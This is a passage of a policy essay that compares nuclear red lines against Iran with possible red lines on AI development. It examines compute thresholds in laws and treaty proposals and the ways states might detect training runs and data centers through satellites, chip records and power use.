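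Iran did not cross the line. It turned part of its uranium gas enriched to 20 percent into solid material for reactor fuel and kept the remaining stock below the threshold. Lebovic points out that Iran was already limiting its stock before an interim agreement in late 2013 imposed tighter limits. The line may have influenced Iran, but sanctions were also hurting its economy, and a more conciliatory president took office in mid-2013.

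Iran could respect Netanyahu's line and still move closer to a bomb, because the line did not cover the rest of its program. The number of centrifuges Iran had installed had grown from a couple of hundred to almost 20,000 in about a dozen years. As Lebovic observes, adding centrifuges to make low-enriched uranium can be as worrying as enlarging a stock at 20 percent. More centrifuges would let Iran produce weapons-grade uranium faster and supply a larger arsenal afterward.

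The agreement that Iran reached with six powers in July 2015 limited several things at once. Its main terms, some of which the parties had settled that April, included these:

- Iran would cut its centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and enrich with only some 5,000 older ones for ten years.
- It would reduce its low-enriched uranium from 10,000 kilograms to 300.
- It would not enrich above 3.67 percent for 15 years.
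- Fordow would do only research, without fissile material, for 15 years.
- Iran would accept far-reaching inspections, and relief from sanctions would depend on its compliance.

The limits on enrichment served a single purpose. According to *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* (Brewer and Nephew, 2019), they meant that Iran would need a year to produce enough material for a bomb, a period known as its breakout time. No single number in the agreement marked the start of danger. The agreement limited Iran's centrifuges, its stock of enriched uranium and its level of enrichment, so Iran could not make up for a limit on one by expanding another.

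President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. When Iran announced in May 2019 that it would stop observing some of the limits, the Trump administration adopted a new red line against any reduction in the one-year breakout time. Brewer and Nephew predicted its failure in *The new red line on Iran will fail*. Breakout time is estimated from uranium stocks, centrifuges and assumptions about how well the centrifuges work, and almost any expansion shortens it. Iran enriched uranium to 4.5 percent and, in January 2021, returned to 20 percent at Fordow. Around then, JINSA estimated that Iran's breakout time might be as little as 2.7 months. Iran began enriching to 60 percent that April.

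### The case for 90 percent

In *A Redline for Iran?* (*Foreign Affairs*, December 2021), Brewer and Miller asked which Iranian advances were worth threatening force to prevent. They estimated Iran's breakout time at perhaps a month and proposed a line at 90 percent enrichment. That level had a recognised meaning that 40 or 75 percent lacked, and inspectors could measure it.

They rejected three later or less visible triggers. A nuclear test would come too late, for the reason Lebovic gives. Weaponization, turning enriched uranium into a working device, was harder to detect and stop because inspectors did not track it. Iran would probably need a year or two to produce a weapon that a missile could carry, so a government waiting for clear signs of weaponization might never see them. A ban on having a bomb program would lead to arguments about intentions, since a state can do much of the research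 without formally deciding to build a bomb.

Ninety percent enrichment does not cleanly separate weapons from other uses. American and British submarines run on uranium enriched to at least that level, so a state could claim a non-explosive use for it. Noronha warns that even uranium enriched to 60 percent could be used in a crude device. In 2012, inspectors found particles at Fordow enriched to 27 percent, when Iran's declared ceiling was 20 percent. Iran blamed technical causes beyond the operator's control. In early 2023, inspectors found particles there enriched to 83.7 percent, and Iran again said this was unintended. A state enforcing a 90 percent limit would have to decide in advance whether a few particles counted as a breach or only deliberate production did, and how much production.

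The larger problem is that a line at one enrichment level lets a country stockpile uranium below that level. Noronha distinguishes vertical escalation (enriching to a higher level) from horizontal escalation (building a larger stock at the same level). By June 2023, Israeli officials were saying publicly that Iran knew 90 percent would cross their line. Iran stayed at 60 percent and increased its stock. By May 2024 it had 142 kilograms, enough for at least three bombs by Noronha's count. That November, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms on June 13, 2025. By Noronha's measure, that would be enough for at least nine bombs.

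*Of Carrots and Sticks (2021)*, a reply on a trade-law blog, rejected the proposal altogether. It argued that economic relief was the only way forward and that relying on the threat of force was delusional.

### When inspectors lose access

Brewer and Miller added a rule that expelling the inspectors counts as crossing the line. Otherwise, Iran could expel them and then enrich to 90 percent, leaving the United States to look for proof that only the inspectors could have supplied. The rule makes the inspected state responsible for avoiding a crisis, which it can do by letting the inspectors stay.

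A government can also expel inspectors gradually. It can bar some of them, remove cameras, delay a visit or refuse entry to one building. Noronha reported in 2024 that Iran had already expelled many inspectors, and suggested a trigger if Iran "fully" prevented the agency from verifying its uranium stocks and weapons work. That wording would allow almost complete obstruction. A workable rule would have to specify which sites and measurements matter and how long a gap the deterring state would tolerate.

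### Which line had Iran crossed?

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined during the 12 days of fighting that followed. The table lists the main red lines the two governments had announced.

| Announced line | Position when the attack began |
|---|---|
| No enrichment by Iran (Israel, before 2006) | Crossed almost two decades earlier |
| Enough 20 percent uranium for one bomb (Netanyahu, 2012) | Crossed; roughly five bombs' worth by May 2024 |
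| Breakout time of at least a year (Trump administration, 2019) | Crossed by early 2021 |
| Enrichment to 90 percent (Israel, 2023) | No public evidence of a crossing |
| No nuclear weapon (successive US presidents) | No public evidence of a crossing |
| A deal within 60 days (Trump, 2025) | Deadline had just passed |

Iran had crossed several old lines without being attacked, and had apparently not crossed the newest technical ones. The only recent line it had clearly crossed was a diplomatic deadline, which Trump mentioned when the bombing began. Israel said Iran had also taken steps toward building a weapon.

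Obstruction was part of the background but was not a clear trigger either. JINSA's *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025) notes that the IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations only hours before the war. The finding concerned years of poor cooperation over undeclared material, but inspectors were still working in the country. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that they had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started.

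After the war, Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, though it let them into each undamaged facility at least once. It told the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards were legally untenable and impracticable because of threats and aggression, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all enrichment*. Lebovic predicted in 2016 that an attack would leave Iran with less reason to admit inspectors, because their findings could help its enemies choose future targets. A rule against obstruction is therefore easiest to defend before anyone has used force, because afterward a state may refuse inspectors either to hide a bomb program or to protect what is left of a legal one.

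On February 27, 2026, the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium (Arms Control Association, *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks*). It could no longer trace the material from one inspection to the next. Israel and the United States attacked again the following day, two days after Iranian negotiators had discussed a pause in enrichment. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that satellite images showed cleanup work at bombed sites but no sign that Iran had restarted its most sensitive activities. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency saw no structured program to make weapons. Trump accused Iran of trying to rebuild its nuclear program, and also spoke of its missiles and of a chance to change the regime.

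A ceasefire between the United States and Iran in April led to a memorandum in June. The two countries agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and left the future of enrichment to a final deal (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Fighting resumed two weeks later, and no final deal has followed. On December 1, Trump said that Washington was no longer seeking one (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*). He has also threatened new strikes in 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail*).

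Inspectors now know much less than they did before the first attack. The IAEA said in November that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether the plant held nuclear material. It also asked for access to the tunnels where Iran is believed to keep its uranium enriched to 60 percent, because it had noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). If Iran enriched some of that uranium to 90 percent today, the agency might not be able to tell.

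### The argument against drawing lines at all

Asculai thought that red lines leave the governments that draw them with bad choices. If they move a line after a rival crosses it, their next warning is less credible. If they keep to a rigid definition, they may have to attack at a bad moment or do nothing about a serious danger that the definition doesn't cover. He expected American or Israeli leaders to make any decision to attack Iran intuitively, weighing technical, political and other considerations together. The two wars fit that prediction better than they fit any published threshold.

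Lebovic adds that a rival can learn from an explicit line how close it may come. He also thinks disputes about where to put the line are really about the rival's motives. Officials who believe Iran would use a bomb to coerce its neighbors want an early line, while those who doubt that Iran wants a bomb accept a distant or vague line. Nobody proposed bombing Japan or South Korea, although their nuclear industries were more developed than Iran's.

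These objections are strong against treating a threshold as an automatic trigger, but weaker against having one. Under both Netanyahu's 2012 limit and the later limit at 90 percent, Iran could tell what to avoid, and it seems to have stayed within each for some time. However, Iran gained little protection by holding to 60 percent, and other governments may conclude that staying below an announced line does not keep them safe. The United States had never formally promised to tolerate everything below 90 percent, so Iran may not have had an assurance to rely on.

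### What carries over to computing

A state developing AI can respect a limit on the size of one training run while accumulating chips, much as Iran respected a limit on enrichment while accumulating uranium. A state trying to deter it would also have to say what happens if it can no longer check. But Iran had a treaty obligation to admit inspectors, and no comparable treaty covers AI data centers, so the two sides would have to agree on access before obstruction could count as crossing a line on computing.

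Inspectors at a uranium plant can weigh the material and analyze stray particles. A training run leaves a model and perhaps some records, but no substance that would let an outsider work out how many operations it took. Computing also has no equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. The physics behind the 90 percent enrichment figure stays the same, whereas developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing.

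Enrichment and AI training also differ in how the work is distributed. A state with uranium enriched to 60 percent has only a few percent of the work left to reach 90 percent, whereas a training run at 10²⁶ operations has nine-tenths of its operations left to reach 10²⁷. A limit just below a feared total could therefore give more warning in computing than in enrichment, provided that the deterring state could see the operations accumulate and knew which total to fear.

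## Choosing a measure: total training compute

Training compute is the most common basis for numerical limits in laws and proposals on advanced AI, largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do.

### How to estimate the total

A rough estimate needs only two numbers. The first is the number of weights in the model, also known as parameters. The second is the amount of training text, counted in tokens, the fragments that the model learns to predict. For every token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The estimate is therefore:

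training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. It uses 37 billion weights for each token and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, according to *How to update if pre-training is dead*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Its pre-training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for all training at about 4 × 10²⁴.

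DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only a small share of them for each token. Someone who knew only the total would estimate its training compute at 6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 18 times too high.

DeepSeek published these details, but most leading American developers keep theirs secret. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, identified 33 public models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025 but had high-precision estimates for only nine. For many of the rest, it inferred the compute from test scores. On models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list.

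Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of 10²⁶, the usual threshold in American law. Epoch's list has it at 6.4 × 10²⁵, while the LessWrong essay puts it at 100 to 200 times DeepSeek's model, or 3 to 6 × 10²⁶. The estimates differ this much even though GPT-4.5 was a commercial product that anyone could test. A government looking at a secret training run abroad would have no test scores, and would have to estimate the total compute from the number of chips and how long they ran.

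### The numbers in laws and proposals

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to official guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the other duties, which include assessing and reducing the model's risks and reporting incidents.

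American rules have used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that size, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that export rules issued shortly before Biden left office used the same number to define "controlled models". The Trump administration dropped those rules too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same threshold.

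Two proposals would go further and stop training at a set total. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes how the US government could ask companies to halt any new run that might exceed 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans runs above 10²⁴.

| Training compute | Where it appears | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
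| 10²² | Draft treaty | Advance report, monitoring, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty | A ban |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Notification, risk assessment and incident reports |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Reports to the federal government |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and incident reports, chiefly for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
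| 10²⁷ | *Keep the Future Human* | A requested halt |

Crossing any of the legal thresholds requires paperwork. Only the draft treaty links a compute threshold to the possible use of force. It would treat any unauthorized training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues foresee that other parties might have to disable the chips of a country that persisted.

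Scher and colleagues set the ban low on purpose, because nobody knows which total would produce a dangerous model and they wanted a margin for error and for more efficient methods. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. To stop people from building on the large models that already exist, the treaty would also ban any further training of them that takes more than 10²³ operations.

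### How well a power of ten stands out

Schelling's subjects tended to pick powers of ten when they tried to name the same number. 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are becoming familiar, and companies have to plan around them. Forecasters are now considering the next power of ten. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asks whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ before June 2027.

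But there are several candidate thresholds. European law uses 10²⁵, American law uses 10²⁶, and the two proposals for a halt differ by a factor of 1,000. Two governments that had to choose the same number without talking would have no obvious choice, like Schelling's commanders if their map showed several roads and no river.

The training program also does the same thing just before and just after each of these totals, and the model's errors fall gradually. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order arbitrary. A government that bombed a data center over a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would struggle to explain why it had tolerated one of 0.9 × 10²⁶, especially since outsiders can rarely tell the two apart.

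A treaty could make up for some of this. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A 151-kiloton test is hardly different from a 150-kiloton one, but both governments had agreed to the limit.

### The same ability for less computing

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls every year as developers improve their training methods and data. A red line set at a fixed amount of training compute therefore allows more capable models each year. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely.

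One of the newest estimates, by Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four studies and works out to a 2.5-fold improvement a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. The last column of the table is calculated from these rates.

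| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Time until work that took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of Tadepalli's four studies | 1.1-fold | 26 years |
| Tadepalli's combined figure | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI's high estimate | 60-fold | 7 months |

The estimates measure somewhat different things. MIRI's tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach each level of ability, which is what matters to a rival trying to stay below a compute threshold. But this kind of estimate relies on few models and can give absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the training compute. As Epoch AI points out, projecting that difference over a year would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, annually.

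Epoch's own best guess, 10-fold a year, has a problem too. It implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not so different. Better training data may explain much of the gain. Another possible explanation is that efficiency gains grow with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs at different scales and found that most of the improvement came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Over a decade, total gains were thousands-fold for the largest runs but perhaps only 20-fold at 10¹⁶.

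If that pattern holds, a low cap would slow some of the progress that undermines the cap, because developers would not train at the scale where new designs help most. This favors a limit such as 10²⁴ operations. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations and conclusions about larger runs are extrapolated.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to limit with a cap. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the computing. A state could stay under a cap and still distill models that its rivals had trained with more computing than the cap allowed, unless the small model's total included the computing used to train the large one. A limit on one country's training therefore gets weaker as other countries release better models.

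### More ability without a larger training run

DeepSeek-R1 came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months, with less training compute. Its release shocked financial markets and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold and far below the American one, so a red line at either number would have missed it.

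Later that year OpenAI released GPT-5, a better model that had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that the company had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A ranking by training compute would have placed the older model above the newer one. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 learned from more data than any model before it, yet did not seem markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5.

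Epoch's article on GPT-5 predicted that GPT-6 would probably return to larger runs, so the drop may have been a one-off. Over the longer term, training compute and capabilities still rise together. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But it also shows that the best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch's capabilities index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. *The least understood driver of AI progress* also describes a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

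Some of this improvement comes from inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that new methods make a trained model more capable by giving it more computing when it runs. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut inference computing tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much computing in training. A state under a training limit could make the opposite trade, training a smaller model that needs more computing for each task but can still do it.

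Companies are already building for this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing for inference in 2025 and the rest for research and training, which had taken the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

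A limit on training compute does not count the inference compute that AI systems use to do research, which is a serious gap in any line meant to prevent an intelligence recursion. In 49 percent of simulations with Tadepalli's model, AI progress accelerated by itself with a fixed stock of chips. The model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing for training or experiments would hold progress back, so a training limit might help more than this figure suggests. *Keep the Future Human* tries to close the gap with a second limit, on how fast a system may run. It suggests 10²⁰ operations a second, about the top speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

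### How many models cross each threshold

In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 became the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP. During 2024, developers announced about two more a month, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The first model Epoch put above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

Two groups forecast that spring how many models would exceed these thresholds. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its more cautious scenario and about 80 in its more aggressive one) and over 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts came out before GPT-5 and assumed that the largest runs would keep growing. Both also count only public models, so they leave out secret projects,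 which a deterring state would worry about most.

The lower threshold already looks small next to current hardware. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could complete that many in a month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so that data center could pass the European threshold in less than a day. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

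### Keeping the line still or moving it

As commercial AI grows, ordinary products will therefore cross a fixed line, and the deterring state must then either attack businesses or leave the crossings unpunished. Better methods also let a determined rival build the feared system while staying below the line.

Regulators mainly worry about covering too many companies, so they want to raise the threshold. The drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they warn that 10²⁵ may soon stop serving its purpose. The European Commission's *QA Commissione UE General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission may update the threshold. Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that rises automatically and covers every model within a factor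 of ten of the largest run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would suit a regulator with a small staff, but it would make no sense as a red line, because a state could raise the limit by training a bigger model.

A government that fears a particular ability has to lower its limit as methods improve, as Yudkowsky proposed. It would have to decide how fast, and estimates of the rate of improvement range from 1.1-fold to 60-fold a year. If it adjusted the limit every year, the limit would soon be a number that nobody remembers, and a company could break the rule by repeating a run that was allowed the year before. Cutting the limit by a factor of ten every few years would keep the number round. But the rival would still see each cut as a new demand, and would have less reason to believe that stopping below the line keeps it safe.

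Taking the number from a law would make this worse. If the EU raised its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ to spare smaller companies, other governments could conclude that runs of up to 10²⁶ were harmless, just when the deterring state wanted to forbid smaller ones.

To deal with this problem, the draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The treaty also restricts research into better training methods, since models could otherwise keep improving below the limit. This restriction makes the red line more complete but much harder to monitor, because a few researchers can work out a better method in an office, without the thousands of chips and large amounts of electricity that a large training run needs.

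### A filter for closer inspection

Compute thresholds were originally meant only to pick out models that deserve closer inspection. Heim and Koessler made the standard case for them in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute correlates with a model's abilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They recommended using it as a first filter and advised against relying on it alone to decide what to do about the models it picks out. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes much the same view.

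The best-known critic of compute thresholds was Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that people who relied on thresholds overestimated how well they could predict which abilities appear at which scale.

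Events since Hooker's paper, including the release of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 and the spread of reasoning models, have mostly supported her criticism of compute as a measure of ability. California and New York still adopted their thresholds after R1 had shown the weakness. That was reasonable, because covering a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork, and a regulator that misses a dangerous model may be able to add it later, as the EU can by designating models itself.

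An airstrike cannot be corrected in this way, so the case for a filter doesn't apply to a line that triggers force. A deterring state could still use the compute threshold as a filter if it demanded an explanation for any run above it and escalated only if the developing state refused. Brewer and Miller's rule on expelling inspectors from Iran worked on the same principle. The developing state would first have to accept that it owes an explanation, and the deterring state would still have to notice the run.

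## Choosing a measure: chips, clusters and sites

A foreign government can see almost nothing of a training run itself, but the hardware fills large buildings and uses as much electricity as a town. The Nvidia H100, which most proposals use as their unit, draws about 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare to the power use of an average American home. A site with 10,000 of these chips needs about 10 megawatts (MW) of power and equipment to remove a similar amount of heat. The chips also come from a few manufacturers, which keep sales records.

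A line on hardware would limit what a state can train, whatever it is currently doing with its chips. To draw one, a government has to know how much training a given number of chips allows and the smallest site it could detect.

### From chips to training runs

Makers publish a chip's peak speed, so the earlier calculation of a run's total needs one more factor:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

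Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption for a large run. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40 percent utilization. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and takes about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations.

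| Chips | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

DeepSeek's reported figures allow a check: training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100. From this, the formula gives 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with the earlier estimate of about 3 × 10²⁴.

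The result depends on the assumptions, though. Many developers now train in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs twice as fast on an H100. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, and calculate that 16 chips would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. The times in the table are two and a half times as long for the same hardware. Two governments could therefore agree on how many chips a site holds and still disagree about how soon it could finish a forbidden run.

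Chips also get faster, so a limit on their number would allow more computing every year. Most proposals avoid this by counting in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's total speed. This measure corrects for faster chips but not for better training methods, which would still let a rival do more with the same hardware.

### What a satellite can see

Epoch AI maintains a public catalog of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat they can remove, then use that to estimate roughly how much power the computers inside use. They estimate how many chips the site holds from the power, the opening date and the owner's known chip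 purchases.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. After correcting such mistakes, they found that about 80 percent of their power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That error could be acceptable for energy planning, but a government enforcing a limit of 100,000 chips might be unable to tell a site with 80,000 from one with 110,000.

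The catalog has grown quickly. It covered 13 of the largest American sites when it opened in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. An interval that wide means that nobody outside the industry knows the total at all well.

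Analysts can also follow sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces a campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when land was first cleared. One building was running by June 2025, another by May 2026 and a third by August, when the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment. The signs of operation were colored blurs from spinning fans in satellite images, water vapor over the cooling towers, and parked cars. If the whole site worked on one run at 40 percent utilization, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days with 16-bit arithmetic or 18 with 8-bit. But Epoch's catalog lists nearby buildings with a common owner or operator as a single site, and notes that they may not share a network.

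The best argument for a line on sites is the 20 months between the start of construction and the first working building. During those months, a deterring state could ask questions, threaten its rival privately and give it time to back down before the site had trained anything. With a line on training compute, the state might have only a few weeks to do this.

### When companies and images disagree

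Companies' announcements are a poor substitute for satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the two at a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the builder, Khazna, announced that work had begun, and an image from the day before was consistent with this. The following April, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and parts of the steel frame still seemed to be missing in August.

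Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", or wanted good publicity. But a company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could alarm a foreign government by making its rival seem closer to a red line than it is.

Outsiders can sometimes catch a violation too. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although the permits on offer covered only 15. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. This worked because the rule concerned large objects outdoors. The Federation's report offers much less hope of catching violations indoors, where a satellite cannot see the chips or what they are doing.

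### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, looked for the site size below which detection methods stop working. They concluded that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that. Large sites need cooling equipment that stands out, while smaller ones can use the same kind as many ordinary buildings.

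Their estimate relies on a single analysis of satellite images, in which a program recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but recognizing a data center in an image is easier than finding one in a large country. The Federation of American Scientists thinks analysts may miss even very large sites unless they already know where to look, and Epoch learns of most of its sites from news, company announcements and other databases before it orders an image.

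Sales records can be used to trace most advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million such chips worldwide and report that Epoch could identify the company that owns 15.7 million of them. They expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Those would be a small share of the total but enough for several very large clusters. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is.

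A site of 10,000 chips would take more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a government worried about runs of that size would probably see the site in time. The same site would reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in three days, and a site of 1,000 chips would reach it in a month. A government worried about smaller runs can therefore rely less on satellites.

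### Training or serving customers

Hardware measures a site's capacity, but a site with enough chips for a forbidden run may never attempt one. Visible-light images are unlikely even to show whether a data center does AI work, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Epoch is more optimistic because AI chips need so much cooling, and at Horinger it left out a group of buildings that lacked cooling equipment. Infrared images can help show whether a site is running, since working chips keep it warm, but they don't show what the chips are doing.

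A site's electricity use is a better clue. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) finds that training and inference use similar amounts of power but in different patterns. During training, thousands of chips run close to full power for days or months, with sudden drops when many pause together. Power use during inference varies more randomly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method for recognizing training from a meter outside the chips, but it relies on simulated data for lack of real measurements.

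Closer access gives much better results. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports using measurements of a single chip's power use to distinguish training from both inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The probe was in the same room as the chip, so a foreign government could use this method only by sending inspectors.

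Outsiders often don't know whose work a site is doing, either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch notes that the details for any one site are often secret. AI Frontiers warns that if China stockpiled advanced chips only to prepare a national cloud-computing service, the United States could mistakenly conclude that China was racing ahead and begin sabotage. A blanket ban on large sites, such as the one Yudkowsky proposes, would avoid this mistake only by forbidding the cloud service too.

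### How large a cluster to allow

Proposed limits differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits from several plans, including *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. These two plans set limits in operations per second, which the table converts to H100s at 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip.

| Limit, in H100s | Proposal | What applies above it |
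|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yudkowsky and Soares | No unmonitored ownership |
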